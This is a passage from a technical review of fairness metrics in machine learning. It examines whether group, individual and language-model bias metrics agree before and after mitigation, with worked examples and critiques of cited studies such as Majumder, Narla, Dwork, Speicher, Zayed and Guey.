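Majumder and colleagues also covered those rates. They counted how many of their 26 metrics moved towards the ideal value after applying reweighing and after applying the Meta Fair Classifier. On COMPAS with reweighing, 15 improved, 7 worsened and 4 stayed the same.

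The paper's text and table caption define the columns in opposite ways, and by the text's definition only 7 metrics improved. The caption is almost certainly right, because it fits the paper's conclusion that most metrics moved towards fairness. It also fits the reported medians for COMPAS, where 21 of the 26 metrics moved closer to the ideal, four of them by just 0.001.

Across all seven datasets, reweighing improved 58% of the results and the Meta Fair Classifier improved 59%. But reweighing made 15 of the 26 metrics worse on the *Titanic* data, and the Meta Fair Classifier did the same on Adult.

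These counts depend heavily on what the toolkit contains, because nine of the 26 metrics measure gaps in the same three rates. The individual gaps are more informative. The table shows the size of the median gap before and after reweighing on the three datasets for which Majumder and colleagues give values.

| Gap | COMPAS | Heart disease | German credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 0.264 → 0.049 | 0.356 → 0.289 | 0.164 → 0 |
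| True positive rate | 0.273 → 0.004 | 0.106 → 0.130 | 0.077 → 0 |
| False positive rate | 0.186 → 0.014 | 0.214 → 0.130 | 0.300 → 0 |
| Precision | 0.040 → 0.138 | 0.091 → 0.009 | 0.059 → 0.059 |
| False omission rate | 0.067 → 0.113 | 0.140 → 0.211 | 0 → 0.500 |

On COMPAS, the first three gaps nearly vanish while the precision gap more than triples. This is expected from the impossibility theorems, because groups with equal error rates but different base rates must differ in precision. The Meta Fair Classifier makes a smaller correction, reducing the selection-rate gap only to 0.205, and the precision gap stays at about 0.04.

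On the heart disease data, the disadvantaged group had a lower true-positive rate than the other group before reweighing and a higher one afterwards, by a slightly larger margin. Most of the selection-rate gap remained. These medians are rough because the dataset has only 297 people, which left about 60 in each test set.

Reweighing improved 19 of 26 metrics on German credit, more than on any other dataset, but it also left a model that approved nearly everyone, with a median selection rate of 97.5%. A lender that approves everyone has no gap in selection rates, true positive rates or false positive rates, so these metrics agree perfectly even though the lender isn't screening applicants. Its precision in each group equals the group's base rate, which would explain why the precision gap didn't change. The jump in the false omission gap means little because it is based on about five refused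 applicants in a test set of 200.

### Improving one metric and checking the rest

Anahideh and colleagues tested whether improving a representative metric also improves the metrics it stands for. They used exponentiated gradient reduction, which turns a fairness constraint into a series of ordinary training problems that penalize some mistakes more than others. On the COMPAS and German credit datasets, reducing the gap on a representative metric also reduced the gaps on metrics closely correlated with it. For example, improving equal opportunity on German credit also improved statistical parity.

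Improving equalized odds on German credit made predictive parity worse, even though the two metrics had a correlation of only 0.02 across the sampled models. A correlation near zero therefore doesn't guarantee that a developer can improve one metric without harming the other.

Anahideh and colleagues also offer a proof that improving a representative metric by ε improves any metric it represents by r × ε, where r is the correlation between them. But a correlation measures how close the relationship between two metrics is to a straight line, not how much one changes when the other does. Among the lenders that differ only in how many good borrowers they refuse from group B, the gaps in selection rates and true positive rates are perfectly correlated, yet the gap in true positive rates changes more than three times as fast. A correlation also describes only the models in the sample, and mitigation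 can produce a model unlike any of them.

Sometimes a method doesn't improve the metric it targets by much. *Simulating Biases for Interpretable Fairness in Offline and Online Classifiers* (2025) used the same training method with two constraints. Requiring demographic parity brought the statistical parity difference close to zero in most cases. Requiring equalized odds often beat the baseline on the study's two fairness metrics, but mostly by a negligible amount.

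### A 64% cut beside a 9% cut

Narla reports some of the most striking differences between metrics. Narla applied ThresholdOptimizer, a Fairlearn tool that chooses separate decision thresholds for each group, in eight evaluations using seven data sources, and ran it once with a demographic parity constraint and once with an equalized odds constraint.

| Data and model | Selection-rate gap, demographic parity constraint | Equalized odds gap, equalized odds constraint |
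|---|---|---|
| School maths results, gradient boosting | 0.237 → 0.215 (9% cut) | 0.314 → 0.114 (64% cut) |
| Health-care survey, logistic regression | 0.069 → 0.013 (81% cut) | 0.034 → 0.030 (12% cut) |

Narla points out that a paper reporting only one of these metrics would present each case as either a clear success or almost no change. That is a good reason to report both, but the two cuts in each row come from different constrained models, so they show only how well the tool reduced each metric when constrained to do so. The model that satisfied equalized odds might also have cut the selection-rate gap by 64%, or it might have doubled it. To find out whether the metrics agree after mitigation, a researcher would have to compute both for each constrained model.

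The percentages also depend on how large the gap was before the change. In the health-care survey, the equalized odds gap started at only 0.034, so there was little to cut.

A change meant to improve one metric may also fail to improve that same metric for new people. For a random forest on the school data, the demographic parity constraint widened the selection-rate gap from 0.235 to 0.363. The tool had chosen its thresholds on the training data, which the forest had fitted almost perfectly. When Narla chose the thresholds on separate records, the gap fell to 0.007.

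### Parity by flagging everyone more often

Narla's lending results show that a good score on one metric can hide a large change in how a model treats people. A gradient boosting model that predicted defaults at Lending Club, an online lender, flagged borrowers in the lowest income quartile 2.78 times as often as those in the highest. The demographic parity constraint brought the ratio to 0.97, close to equality.

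However, the model now predicted default for about 40% of borrowers in every quartile, up from less than 4%, although only 20% of borrowers in the data defaulted. If the lender refused everyone the model flagged, low-income applicants would be much worse off than before, despite the near-perfect ratio. The largest difference between quartiles fell only slightly, from 0.024 to 0.018.

The fairness constraint may not be the main reason more people were flagged. The original model used the usual 50% threshold, whereas ThresholdOptimizer chose thresholds to maximise balanced accuracy, the average of the true positive and true negative rates. When one borrower in five defaults, catching a defaulter adds four times as much to balanced accuracy as correctly clearing someone who repays, so maximising it means flagging anyone whose risk of default exceeds 20%. A model tuned for balanced accuracy alone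 would probably have flagged many more people too. Narla acknowledges that separating the two effects would require such a model, which the study didn't include.

### Different winners for different metrics

A developer's choice of mitigation method also depends on the fairness metric. In *Cascaded Debiasing*, Ghai, Mishra and Mueller (2022) tested nine methods and 50 combinations of them on Adult, COMPAS, German credit and bank marketing data, using logistic regression throughout. They scored the results on nine fairness metrics, and the best option was different for nearly every metric.

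For at least seven of the nine metrics, ten or more of the 59 mitigation options scored worse than the unmodified model. Across all the metrics, one combination of three methods appeared in the top ten most often. Replacing its last step with equalized-odds post-processing produced the combination that appeared most often in the bottom ten. The rankings average only three random splits per dataset, so small differences between neighbouring options may be noise.

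Ghai and colleagues also found that 13 options narrowed the gap in false negative rates on the Adult data, but 10 of them raised that rate for at least one group. The other three lowered it for both men and women.

### Tracing agreement back to the inputs

None of these experiments explains which features of the data make two metrics respond alike. *A Game-Theoretic Framework for Measuring and Explaining Metric Compatibility* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, ICML 2026) approaches this question by breaking each metric down by the model's input attributes.

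The idea comes from cooperative game theory, where an interaction is what a coalition of players contributes beyond the contributions of its smaller subsets. Here the players are attributes such as income or postcode. Listing the contribution of every coalition to a metric gives that metric's interaction vector. The compatibility of two metrics is the cosine similarity of their vectors u and v:

Σuᵢvᵢ / √(Σuᵢ² × Σvᵢ²)

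It is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are orthogonal and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Here are made-up vectors for a model with two attributes:

| Coalition | Accuracy | Selection-rate gap | True-positive-rate gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income alone | 0.10 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Postcode alone | 0 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Extra effect of both together | 0 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

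The two gaps have a similarity of 0.98, because both come almost entirely from the postcode. Accuracy and the selection-rate gap have a similarity of 0. With these numbers, a developer could drop the postcode and shrink both gaps without losing any accuracy.

Zhang and colleagues analysed six datasets, seven models and six mitigation methods. The median compatibility between fairness and utility (performance measures such as accuracy) was about 0, so the two were often unrelated rather than opposed. Where they did conflict, the conflict came from a few small sets of attributes.

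They also found that mitigation weakened both compatible and conflicting relationships. If this holds for pairs of fairness metrics, their correlations will be weaker after mitigation than in the original models. Developers would then need to recheck any short list of metrics they chose before mitigation.

### Which gaps move together

| Gaps | Usual result of mitigation | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
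| Selection rate and true positive rate | Shrink together | The second can reopen in the other direction as selection rates get closer |
| True positive rate and false positive rate | Shrink together | Adversarial debiasing closed the first and left the second almost unchanged |
| Error rates and precision | Conflict when the correction is large and base rates differ | Precision barely changed after a small correction on COMPAS |
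| Selection rate and false omission rate | The second widened as the first shrank on COMPAS and heart disease data | Unreliable when the model refuses very few people |

The first two rows have the most evidence because they draw on 256 combinations of method and task. The last two rely mainly on two or three datasets and on arithmetic, although the arithmetic strongly supports the third row.

A developer who cares about precision as well as error rates therefore has to include both in the target. *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics* (2025) describes a post-processing method that seeks the most accurate decisions while keeping the gaps in selection rates, true positive rates, false positive rates and precision within set tolerances. The method can also limit the gap in false omission rates. *MIFair* (2026) instead describes a method that penalises one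 kind of unfairness at a time during training. It concludes from its experiments that the different notions of fairness are inherently incompatible, so the developer has to decide which one matters most.

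## Do individual and group metrics behave differently?

Friedler and colleagues left individual fairness out of their benchmark, so their correlations can't show whether it adds anything to a list of group metrics. Individual metrics should be likely to behave "fundamentally differently" because they don't start by dividing people into groups. In experiments, they do usually vary separately from group metrics, but often only because they track a system's accuracy.

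### Similar people, similar decisions

The standard definition comes from Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*. It starts from a distance d(x, y), between 0 and 1, that expresses how different two people are for the task at hand. A system M is fair if, for every pair of people,

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

M(x) is the set of probabilities of each possible decision for person x, and D measures how far apart two such sets are. For a yes-or-no decision, D can be the difference in the chance of a yes. If two loan applicants are 0.1 apart and one has a 70% chance of approval, the other's chance must be between 60% and 80%.

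Ordinary thresholds break this condition. An applicant just above the threshold has a 100% chance of a loan and one just below it has none, however alike they are. Dwork and colleagues therefore let the system decide partly at random. Among the systems that meet the condition, they pick the one with the lowest expected loss for the decision-maker.

They wanted this protection because statistical parity permits obvious unfairness to individuals. An advertiser could show an offer equally often to two groups, but choose people who are likely to want it in one group and people who are unlikely to want it in the other.

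They also worked out how large a selection-rate gap their condition allows. The limit is the earthmover distance between the groups, which is the smallest average distance the members of one group would have to move to match the mix of people in the other. The earlier lender's applicants had a 90%, 50% or 10% chance of repaying, with 30, 40 and 30 such applicants in group A and 10, 30 and 60 in group B. If the distance between two applicants is the difference in their chances, turning B into A means moving 20 people from 50% to 90% and 30 from 10% to 50%, an average move of 0.20 across the 100 members.

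A lender that met the condition could therefore have a selection-rate gap of at most 0.20. The lender in that example had a gap of 0.30. It approved everyone at 50% and nobody at 10%, although these applicants were only 0.4 apart.

### Who counts as similar

Dwork and colleagues acknowledged that finding the distance is the hard part. They imagined that a regulator might set it or a civil rights organisation might propose it, and that it would be open to public debate. But 200 loan applicants make 19,900 pairs, and each pair needs a distance. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) points out that an employer with just three applicants, who differ in degrees and experience, may struggle to decide which two are closest and by how much. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) suggests asking a panel of experts to score a small sample of pairs, although this can't guarantee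 that the condition holds for the rest.

The consistency score avoids the problem by using distances between data records. It compares each person's decision ŷᵢ, coded 1 or 0, with the decisions for the k people whose records are most similar:

consistency = 1 − (1/n) Σ |ŷᵢ − average decision for i's k nearest neighbours|

If four of an approved applicant's five neighbours also got loans, the term for that applicant is 0.2. A score of 1 means that everyone got the same decision as their neighbours. (Majumder and colleagues print the formula with the neighbours' decisions summed instead of averaged, which would penalise perfect agreement.)

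Majumder and colleagues calculated consistency and the difference between the groups' base rates for the recorded outcomes in their seven datasets. Under AIF360's cut-offs, six datasets were fair by one metric and unfair by the other, and COMPAS was unfair by both.

That behaviour is different, but it reveals little about discrimination. Consistency falls whenever people with similar records have different outcomes, which happens in any dataset where the outcome is hard to predict. It can also be high when discrimination is blatant. If the records include sex, or something closely linked to it, a man's nearest neighbours will mostly be other men, so a lender that approved every man and no women could score close to 1.

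### One index for individuals and groups

Speicher, Heidari and colleagues (2018), in *A Unified Approach to Quantifying Algorithmic Unfairness*, did without a distance by assuming that people deserve the decision that matches their recorded outcome. They gave each person a benefit, the decision minus the outcome plus 1:

bᵢ = ŷᵢ − yᵢ + 1

An applicant who gets the right decision has a benefit of 1. A defaulter who gets a loan has 2, and a good borrower who is refused has 0. Speicher and colleagues then measured inequality in these benefits with the generalized entropy index, which economists use for incomes. For n people with average benefit μ, it is

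E = 1/[nα(α − 1)] × Σ[(bᵢ/μ)^α − 1]

where α is a constant that the analyst chooses. Their experiments used α = 2. For the original lender, the benefits are:

| | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit 0 | 10 | 6 | 16 |
| Benefit 1 | 80 | 80 | 160 |
| Benefit 2 | 10 | 14 | 24 |
| Average benefit | 1.00 | 1.08 | 1.04 |
| Average squared benefit | 1.20 | 1.36 | 1.28 |

Total inequality is ½ × (1.28/1.04² − 1), or about 0.092. It is exactly the sum of inequality between groups and inequality within them. To find the between-group part, we replace each person's benefit with their group's average. The average squared benefit is then 1.0832, so the between-group part is ½ × (1.0832/1.04² − 1), or about 0.0007, which is under 1% of the total.

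A group's average benefit equals its selection rate minus its base rate, plus 1. The between-group part is therefore zero when the gap in selection rates equals the gap in base rates. The analyst in the earlier example who trusted the repayment records used this same standard. By that standard, the lender slightly favours group B, although it approves fewer of B's members.

The small scale of the between-group part explains why Majumder and colleagues almost always labelled it "fair" under their cut-off of 0.1. For two groups of equal size with average benefits m₁ and m₂, the between-group part is

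½ × [(m₁ − m₂)/(m₁ + m₂)]²

The between-group part reaches 0.1 only when one group's average benefit is about 2.6 times the other's. If the lender approved everyone in group A and nobody in group B, the average benefits would be 1.5 and 0.7. The between-group part would then be 0.066, so the lender would still pass.

Majumder and colleagues list 42 verdicts for between-group metrics, and only two are "unfair". Both are for coefficients of variation on the *Titanic* data. A cut-off of 0.1 on a coefficient of variation corresponds to 0.0025 on the entropy index, so it is 40 times stricter than a cut-off of 0.1 on the index itself.

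### Whether the two kinds conflict

Many researchers assume that making a model fairer to groups makes it less fair to individuals. Suppose an employer finds that its model favours men, and adjusts it until women get interviews at the same rate. A rejected man can then point to women with very similar qualifications who got interviews. The same complaint arises when each group has its own threshold, as in the diabetes example.

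Dwork and colleagues showed how severe the conflict can be. Suppose a lender's customers fall into two clusters, one with good credit and one with poor, and nearly everyone in a minority group has poor credit. Parity requires the lender to show the minority its better offer as often as it shows everyone else. The similarity condition requires it to treat other customers with poor credit the same way as the minority. The lender can do both only by treating almost all its customers alike, which makes the credit records useless. Dwork and colleagues proposed requiring parity and applying the similarity condition strictly only within each group.

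In *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, Reuben Binns replies that the conflict comes from how people apply the metrics, and that the underlying principles are compatible. The rejected man is similar to the women only if raw qualifications are the right comparison. If a college believes that disadvantage lowers one group's admissions test scores by 100 points, it can count a 1,500 from that group as similar to a 1,600 from the other. An individual metric with this adjustment rests on the same assumption as statistical parity, that the gap in the records is unjust, while one without it is closer to equal calibration, which does not correct for the gap.

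Binns makes a good case that the principles are compatible, but metrics that share an assumption can still behave differently. The employer could achieve statistical parity by choosing women at random, but this would score poorly on an individual metric even with the adjustment. Binns's reply also limits what experiments can show, since a conflict under one definition of similarity might disappear under another.

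One of Rahman and colleagues' eight metrics, an individual metric, makes an adjustment of this kind by shifting the disadvantaged group's baseline by a constant before matching people across groups. However, all their individual metrics average the ratio of the two people's predicted probabilities over many matched pairs. If one member of the disadvantaged group gets half their match's probability and another gets one and a half times their match's, the average is 1, which counts as parity. This averaging makes the metrics closer to group metrics that control for merit.

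### Experiments that measure both

Speicher and colleagues varied the decision threshold of a logistic regression on COMPAS. The total inequality index reached about 0.6, but the part due to differences between race and gender groups never exceeded about 0.01. They then used a method by Zafar and colleagues to bring the false negative rates of white and non-white defendants closer together. This reduced the between-group part, but inequality among white defendants rose almost steadily. For some settings, total inequality rose too.

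They also proved that, at a given level of accuracy, minimising only the between-group part leads to a higher total than minimising the total directly, unless the same model minimises both. This compares two optimal models, so it doesn't mean that mitigation will make an ordinary model less fair to individuals.

In Majumder and colleagues' study, reweighing nearly closed the selection-rate gap on COMPAS but barely changed the entropy index, which fell from 0.193 to 0.189.

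Rus, Yates and de Rijke (2024) found a similar pattern in recruitment in *A Study of Pre-processing Fairness Intervention Methods for Ranking People*. They used online biographies to rank candidates for each of 28 occupations, after changing the data in one of three ways. CIF-Rank estimates what a candidate's data would have been if they had belonged to another group. LFR and iFair replace the data with a version meant to hide group membership, and iFair specifically targets individual fairness. For comparison, the researchers also used FA*IR, which re-ranks a finished list to guarantee one gender a minimum share of the top places.

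| Method | Protected gender's share of the top ten | Individual fairness (1 is best) | Ranking quality (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| CIF-Rank | 22% | 0.72 | 0.93 |
| LFR | 26% | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| iFair | 27% | 0.72 | 0.52 |
| FA*IR, strictest setting | 77% | 0.72 | 0.90 |

The individual fairness score is probably too insensitive to support Rus and colleagues' conclusion that there was no trade-off between diversity and individual fairness. The score compares the difference in two candidates' exposure in the ranking with the difference between their records. It stayed at 0.72 even when the protected gender's share nearly quadrupled or the ranking became much worse. The gains in diversity were also uneven. In a second dataset, with 44 occupations, iFair raised the under-represented gender's share in 14 and the over-represented gender's share in 20.

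The most direct comparison applies the same formulas to groups and individuals. In *Stairway to Fairness*, Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues (2025) had four language models recommend films, jobs and music, with and without information about the user's sensitive attributes, which gave eight systems per dataset. They scored each user's top ten recommendations from 0 to 1 by how well they matched the user's later choices, then measured inequality in these scores across individuals and across groups defined by combinations of three attributes. The table shows the Gini index, where 0 is perfect equality, for GLM-4-9B without the sensitive information.

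| Recommendations | Between groups | Between individuals |
|---|---|---|
| Films | 0.13 | 0.71 |
| Music | 0.16 | 0.46 |
| Jobs | 0.83 | 0.96 |

Averaging over a group hides most of the variation among its members, so the individual values are higher. How the measures rank systems is better evidence of different behaviour than this gap. Rampisela and colleagues counted two rankings as equivalent if Kendall's rank correlation was at least 0.9, and no individual measure consistently met that standard with any group measure. The standard is strict, because eight systems form 28 pairs and two reversed pairs are enough to fail. The group measure that came closest, the coefficient of variation, had correlations of 0.64 to 0.79 with individual measures, or about three to five reversed pairs. By the Gini index, the system that was fairest to groups was always also the fairest to individuals.

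### Inequality or inaccuracy

Much of this difference arises because individual inequality indices respond to mistakes of any kind. If a system makes equal numbers of false positives and false negatives, the average benefit is 1 and Speicher and colleagues' index is exactly half the error rate. The original lender has an error rate of 0.20 and an index of 0.092, close to half that rate. Reweighing can therefore shift errors from one group to another without changing the index much.

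The index can improve even as the error rate gets worse. If the lender approved all 200 applicants, its index would fall to 0.047, about half its original value, but its accuracy would fall from 80% to 40%. Wrongly approving someone raises the average benefit, which makes the remaining inequality look smaller.

Inaccuracy also explains most of the inequality in the film recommendations. For 62% of users, GLM-4-9B recommended no film that they later chose, so they scored 0. Even if all the other users had scored the same as each other, the Gini index would have been 0.62, and it was actually 0.71. Developers already report the hit rate, which gives much of the same information as the Gini index.

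Individual metrics can also conflict with each other. Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Individual User Fairness with User Similarity and Effectiveness Disparity* that existing measures for recommender systems account for either the quality of users' recommendations or the similarity between users, but never both. Their new measure takes the difference in recommendation quality between two users, weights it by how similar their past choices are, and averages over all pairs.

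Combining the two ideas brings the measure closer to Dwork and colleagues' definition, but bad recommendations can still score as fair. On data from a video platform, one of seven recommenders found a suitable item for only 4% of users. It was the fairest of the seven by both the standard deviation and the new measure, calculated from the same kind of quality score, because nearly all users got equally bad recommendations. It was the least fair by the Gini index, which divides by the average score, because that average was close to zero.

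By Friedler and colleagues' test, most of these individual metrics belong on the list. But a metric that differs from group metrics mainly because it counts errors adds little to a report that already includes accuracy. Similarity-based metrics add more because they can detect when similar applicants get different decisions, which no confusion matrix shows. Suppose two lenders each refuse six of the 30 good borrowers in group B. One refuses the six with the thinnest credit records, and the other refuses six at random. If everything else is the same, the two lenders have identical group metrics and entropy indices, but only the second gives near-identical applicants different decisions for no reason. A consistency score could reveal this if it used the right features. Before relying on one, an analyst could shuffle the decisions among similar applicants and check that the score falls.

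## Do metrics for language models, recommendations and faces agree with one another?

Fairness metrics for systems that write text, recommend films or recognise faces generally agree with one another much less than metrics for tabular data do. Most tabular metrics are calculated from the same four cells of the confusion matrix, so their definitions guarantee much of their agreement. The newer metrics often have no numbers in common. For example, one might score how toxic a language model's sentences are, while another counts how often the model assumes that a nurse is a woman. A low correlation alone can't show whether two metrics measure different things or measure the same thing badly.

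### From word representations to prompts

The first bias metrics for language models examined the lists of numbers a model uses internally to represent words. If the numbers for "engineer" are closer to those for "he" than to those for "she", the model counts as biased. Zayed, Mordido and colleagues (2024) review the evidence against these metrics in *Why Don't Prompt-Based Fairness Metrics Correlate?*. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues found in 2021 that this kind of bias did not correlate with bias in applications. Delobelle and colleagues found in 2022 that the measured bias depended heavily on the template sentences researchers used.

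Some of the early conflict may have come from comparing unlike metrics. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) makes this criticism and applies one metric to both the original model and the same model with different prompts. By that metric, Llama 3 8B's gender bias in matching people to occupations kept the same direction throughout.

Zayed and colleagues studied prompt-based metrics, which look at what a model writes. The researcher gives the model the start of a text that mentions a group, such as Muslims or Christians, and lets the model continue. A second program scores how toxic the continuation is. If tₛ is the toxicity for group s and t̄ is the average over all groups, then

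bias = average over prompts of Σ |t̄ − tₛ|

Suppose the continuations for three religions have toxicity scores of 0.02, 0.04 and 0.09. The average is 0.05, so the bias is 0.03 + 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.08. A model that is twice as toxic about every religion would have a bias of 0.16, although the ratios between religions are the same. The metric therefore partly measures how toxic a model is in general.

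### Choosing prompts until the metrics agree

Zayed and colleagues compared three sets of prompts, BOLD, HolisticBias and HONEST, on ten small and now old models, ranging from GPT-2 to the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J. The Pearson correlation between two metrics was 0.30 for gender bias and 0.18 for religious bias. These figures are imprecise because they come from only ten models, and the 95% confidence interval for the gender correlation runs from about −0.41 to 0.78.

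The researchers give six reasons for the low agreement:

- **Sentence structure:** a model may respond differently to the active and the passive voice.
- **Wording:** "the U.S." and "America" can produce different answers.
- **Source of the prompts:** a model may do better on text that resembles its training data.
- **What counts as bias:** BOLD's designers used toxicity and sentiment, among other things, whereas HONEST's designers counted hurtful words.
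- **Content of the prompts:** some prompts invite a hurtful reply and others don't.
- **Groups covered:** for gender, BOLD covers actors and actresses, while HolisticBias also includes transgender and non-binary people.

The first three are mostly noise, since a paraphrase shouldn't change how biased a model is. The other three are differences in what the metrics measure. Zayed and colleagues removed one of those differences by scoring all three sets of prompts for toxicity.

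To deal with the wording, their method, CAIRO, has three language models each write five paraphrases of the original prompts. It then tries different combinations of the 15 paraphrases, always together with the originals, and keeps the combinations for which the metrics correlate best. This raised the correlations to 0.90 for gender and 0.98 for religion.

Most of that gain comes from the selection. If random wording were the main problem, averaging over more paraphrases should also have raised the correlation for a typical combination, but it didn't. There are 6,435 ways to choose seven paraphrases out of 15, and with only ten models, some combinations will correlate strongly by luck. Zayed and colleagues report p-values of 0.0009 and 0.00006, which would need to be corrected for the size of the search. A fair test would choose the paraphrases using one set of models and calculate the correlation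 on another.

The choice of prompts also changed which models ranked as most biased. After CAIRO was applied, BOLD and HolisticBias both rated OPT 1.3B as the model with the most religious bias. But only two of the five models ranked most biased beforehand were still in the top five. Zayed and colleagues acknowledge that correlated metrics can still measure the wrong thing, and that someone could use the same search to find prompts that produce toxic text.

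### Agreement on current models

*Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (Guey, Bougault and colleagues, 2026) applied ten tools for measuring workplace gender bias to ten more recent models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2. Eight tools detected bias. The other two, BBQ and BiasAsker, use direct questions about stereotypes, which nearly all the models now answer neutrally.

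The eight tools did not agree on which models were the most biased. Kendall's W, which measures agreement among several rankings, was 0.07. It is 1 when all the rankings are identical and averages about 0.12 for eight random rankings. A buyer who used one of these tools to choose a model could easily choose a different model with another tool.

The results were similar for bias between elite and working-class job candidates. For age, W was 0.32, which is higher than chance would usually produce. But this result came from seven models and was no longer significant once the researchers left out the tools whose scores barely varied.

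Other studies report the same weak agreement:

- *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) applied two tests of gender bias to 16 reward models, which score answers during the training of language models. The correlation between the tests was 0.38 and not statistically significant.
- *Dual-Metric Evaluation of Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) used stereotypes from Nepal. How readily a model agreed with a stereotype was a poor guide to whether it reproduced the stereotype when completing a text.
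- *Bias in Language Models* (2024) compared contrived tests with realistic writing tasks. Using the contrived tests to pick the least biased model for a realistic task worked no better than chance, and the realistic tasks were themselves largely uncorrelated.

Fairness metrics sometimes agree. *LLMs on Trial* (2025) tested language models as judges and found that the errors of more biased models were also more unevenly distributed. However, models that gave less consistent judgments showed fewer significant biases.

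### What a bias benchmark may be measuring instead

A language model's bias ranking can depend on how bias is measured. *Are Bias Evaluation Methods Biased?* (Berrayana, Rooney and colleagues, 2025) ranked five models by three methods, using the same nationalities each time. Llama 3.1 8B came last on the BBQ benchmark, second when another language model judged its answers, and third by the sentiment of its text.

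One BBQ question describes a British friend who was rude to the guests at a party and an Iranian friend who was not, then asks who is a rude guest. Llama replied that the question could not be answered. BBQ counts this as an error because the text describes the British friend as rude, although the reply stereotypes nobody.

The judge was unreliable in a different way. When asked why men are obsessed with sports, one model replied, "They are competitive." The judge gave this answer 7 out of 10, which counted as unbiased. It gave 5, which counted as biased, to a longer answer from Llama that attributed the obsession to cultural, historical and psychological factors. The judge, Llama 3.1 70B, was also one of the five models in the ranking.

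In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) looked for such problems on a larger scale. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept the 48 benchmarks that ranked models reliably. For each benchmark they suspected of measuring another concept, they calculated its average absolute correlation with benchmarks of that other concept and subtracted the same average for benchmarks of its own concept. A positive result means the benchmark correlates more strongly, on average, with benchmarks of the other concept than with those of its own.

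In the comparison of reasoning with bias, BBQ accuracy scored 0.15, with a 95% interval from 0.07 to 0.23. A model that reasons badly can rely on a stereotype in a question, but it can also just misread the question. This matters in practice because BBQ accuracy was the only bias benchmark from the collection that OpenAI reported for GPT-5 and Anthropic reported for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Another benchmark, DecodingTrust-Fair, applies a tabular metric to language models. The model predicts from a person's age, education, race and sex whether they earn more than $50,000, and its score is based on the gap in selection rates. Scores on this benchmark correlated more strongly with tests of knowledge than with other tests of bias, and models that did better on the knowledge tests tended to score worse on DecodingTrust-Fair. As in the lender example, better predictions can widen the selection-rate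 gap when base rates differ.

Desai and colleagues also found that a benchmark's design mattered more than its subject. Scores for race and gender from the same benchmark correlated much more strongly than gender scores from different benchmarks. A regression on pairs of benchmarks gave a coefficient of 0.275 for sharing a scoring format and 0.138 for sharing a concept. Two bias metrics may therefore agree mainly because both use multiple-choice questions.

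### Different constructs or noisy measurement

Guey and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by checking each tool's reliability. They split a tool's questions into two halves, ranked the models on each half, and compared the two rankings. After a standard correction for test length, the most reliable tools, WinoBias and a hiring test, had reliabilities of only 0.57 and 0.56. The researchers' own tool, BiasLab, had a reliability of 0.11.

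Unreliable tools can't agree closely even if they measure the same thing. The expected correlation between two measures with reliabilities r₁ and r₂ is at most

√(r₁ × r₂)

The limit is about 0.56 for WinoBias and the hiring test, but only about 0.21 for BiasLab and Marked Personas, which has a reliability of 0.39.

The researchers then added six weaker models to increase the differences between models. The reliability of Marked Personas rose to 0.71, but agreement between tools did not recover. Guey and colleagues take this as evidence that the tools measure different things, but stress that it isn't proof. The evidence is fairly weak because most of the tools remained unreliable. BiasLab's reliability rose only to 0.22, which limits its expected correlation with Marked Personas to about 0.40, and two of the six tools in this comparison still had no usable reliability. The six did not include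 WinoBias or the hiring test.

The direction of the bias is better evidence. In the table, a positive score means the bias favours men or fits the usual stereotype, and a negative score means it favours women.

| Tool | What the model has to do | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Marked Personas | Describe a person | +0.57 |
| WinoBias | Decide whom a pronoun refers to | +0.27 |
| OpinionQA | Rate opinions about work | +0.19 |
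| Hiring test | Choose between two equal candidates | −0.37 |
| BiasLab | Agree or disagree with mirrored statements | −0.38 |

Models tend to follow stereotypes when they write freely and to favour women when they have to choose. Random noise is unlikely to produce this pattern. The same split appeared in the class test, where the models chose the working-class candidate in 273 of 278 hiring decisions.

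But some of the disagreement about rankings comes from how Guey and colleagues scored the models. Their main analysis ignored the sign of each score and ranked models by distance from zero. Mistral Large scored +0.83 on WinoBias and 0.00 on the hiring test, while Qwen3-235B scored +0.18 and −0.83. Mistral therefore ranks as the more biased model on WinoBias, but Qwen does on the hiring test. If the signs are kept, Mistral scores higher than Qwen on both tests, where a higher score means more favourable to men.

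Across the nine models with scores on both tools, the Spearman correlation is −0.61 without the signs and 0.54 with them. Nine models are too few for either figure to be precise, but 0.54 is close to the maximum the tools' reliabilities allow. The two tools may rank models fairly similarly by which way they lean relative to one another, but differently by how far they are from neutral. Keeping the signs for all eight tools raised W from 0.07 to 0.21, just short of statistical significance.

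*BiAxisBias* (2026) compared a model's choice with the reason it gave, and cautions that a disagreement between the two doesn't validate either as a measure of bias. Before a buyer ranks similar models by one audit, the audit should at least give the same ranking when repeated with new questions. Guey and colleagues estimate that to reach a reliability of 0.8, the hiring test would need about 38 questions instead of 12, and BiasLab about 1,000 instead of 32.

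### When two calculations of one metric disagree

Bad measurement alone can badly distort fairness metrics for models that predict a quantity. For a model that predicts salaries, the counterpart of demographic parity requires predictions to have the same distribution in both groups. Measuring the departure from this requires the density ratio, which is how much more common each predicted salary is in one group than in the other. This ratio is hard to calculate directly because a continuous prediction can take any value.

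A common shortcut for estimating the ratio is to train a classifier to infer a person's group from their predicted salary. If the groups are equally large and the classifier gives someone a 75% chance of being in group A, the estimated ratio is 0.75 / 0.25 = 3. Any classifier that outputs probabilities works, and in principle they should all give similar estimates.

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of the Sensitivity of Density-Ratio Estimation Based Fairness Measurement* tested this on 22 models for each of three datasets (law students, crime and insurance). The table gives the Spearman correlations between pairs of estimates of the same metric.

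| Classifiers compared | Law students | Crime | Insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic and ridge regression | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
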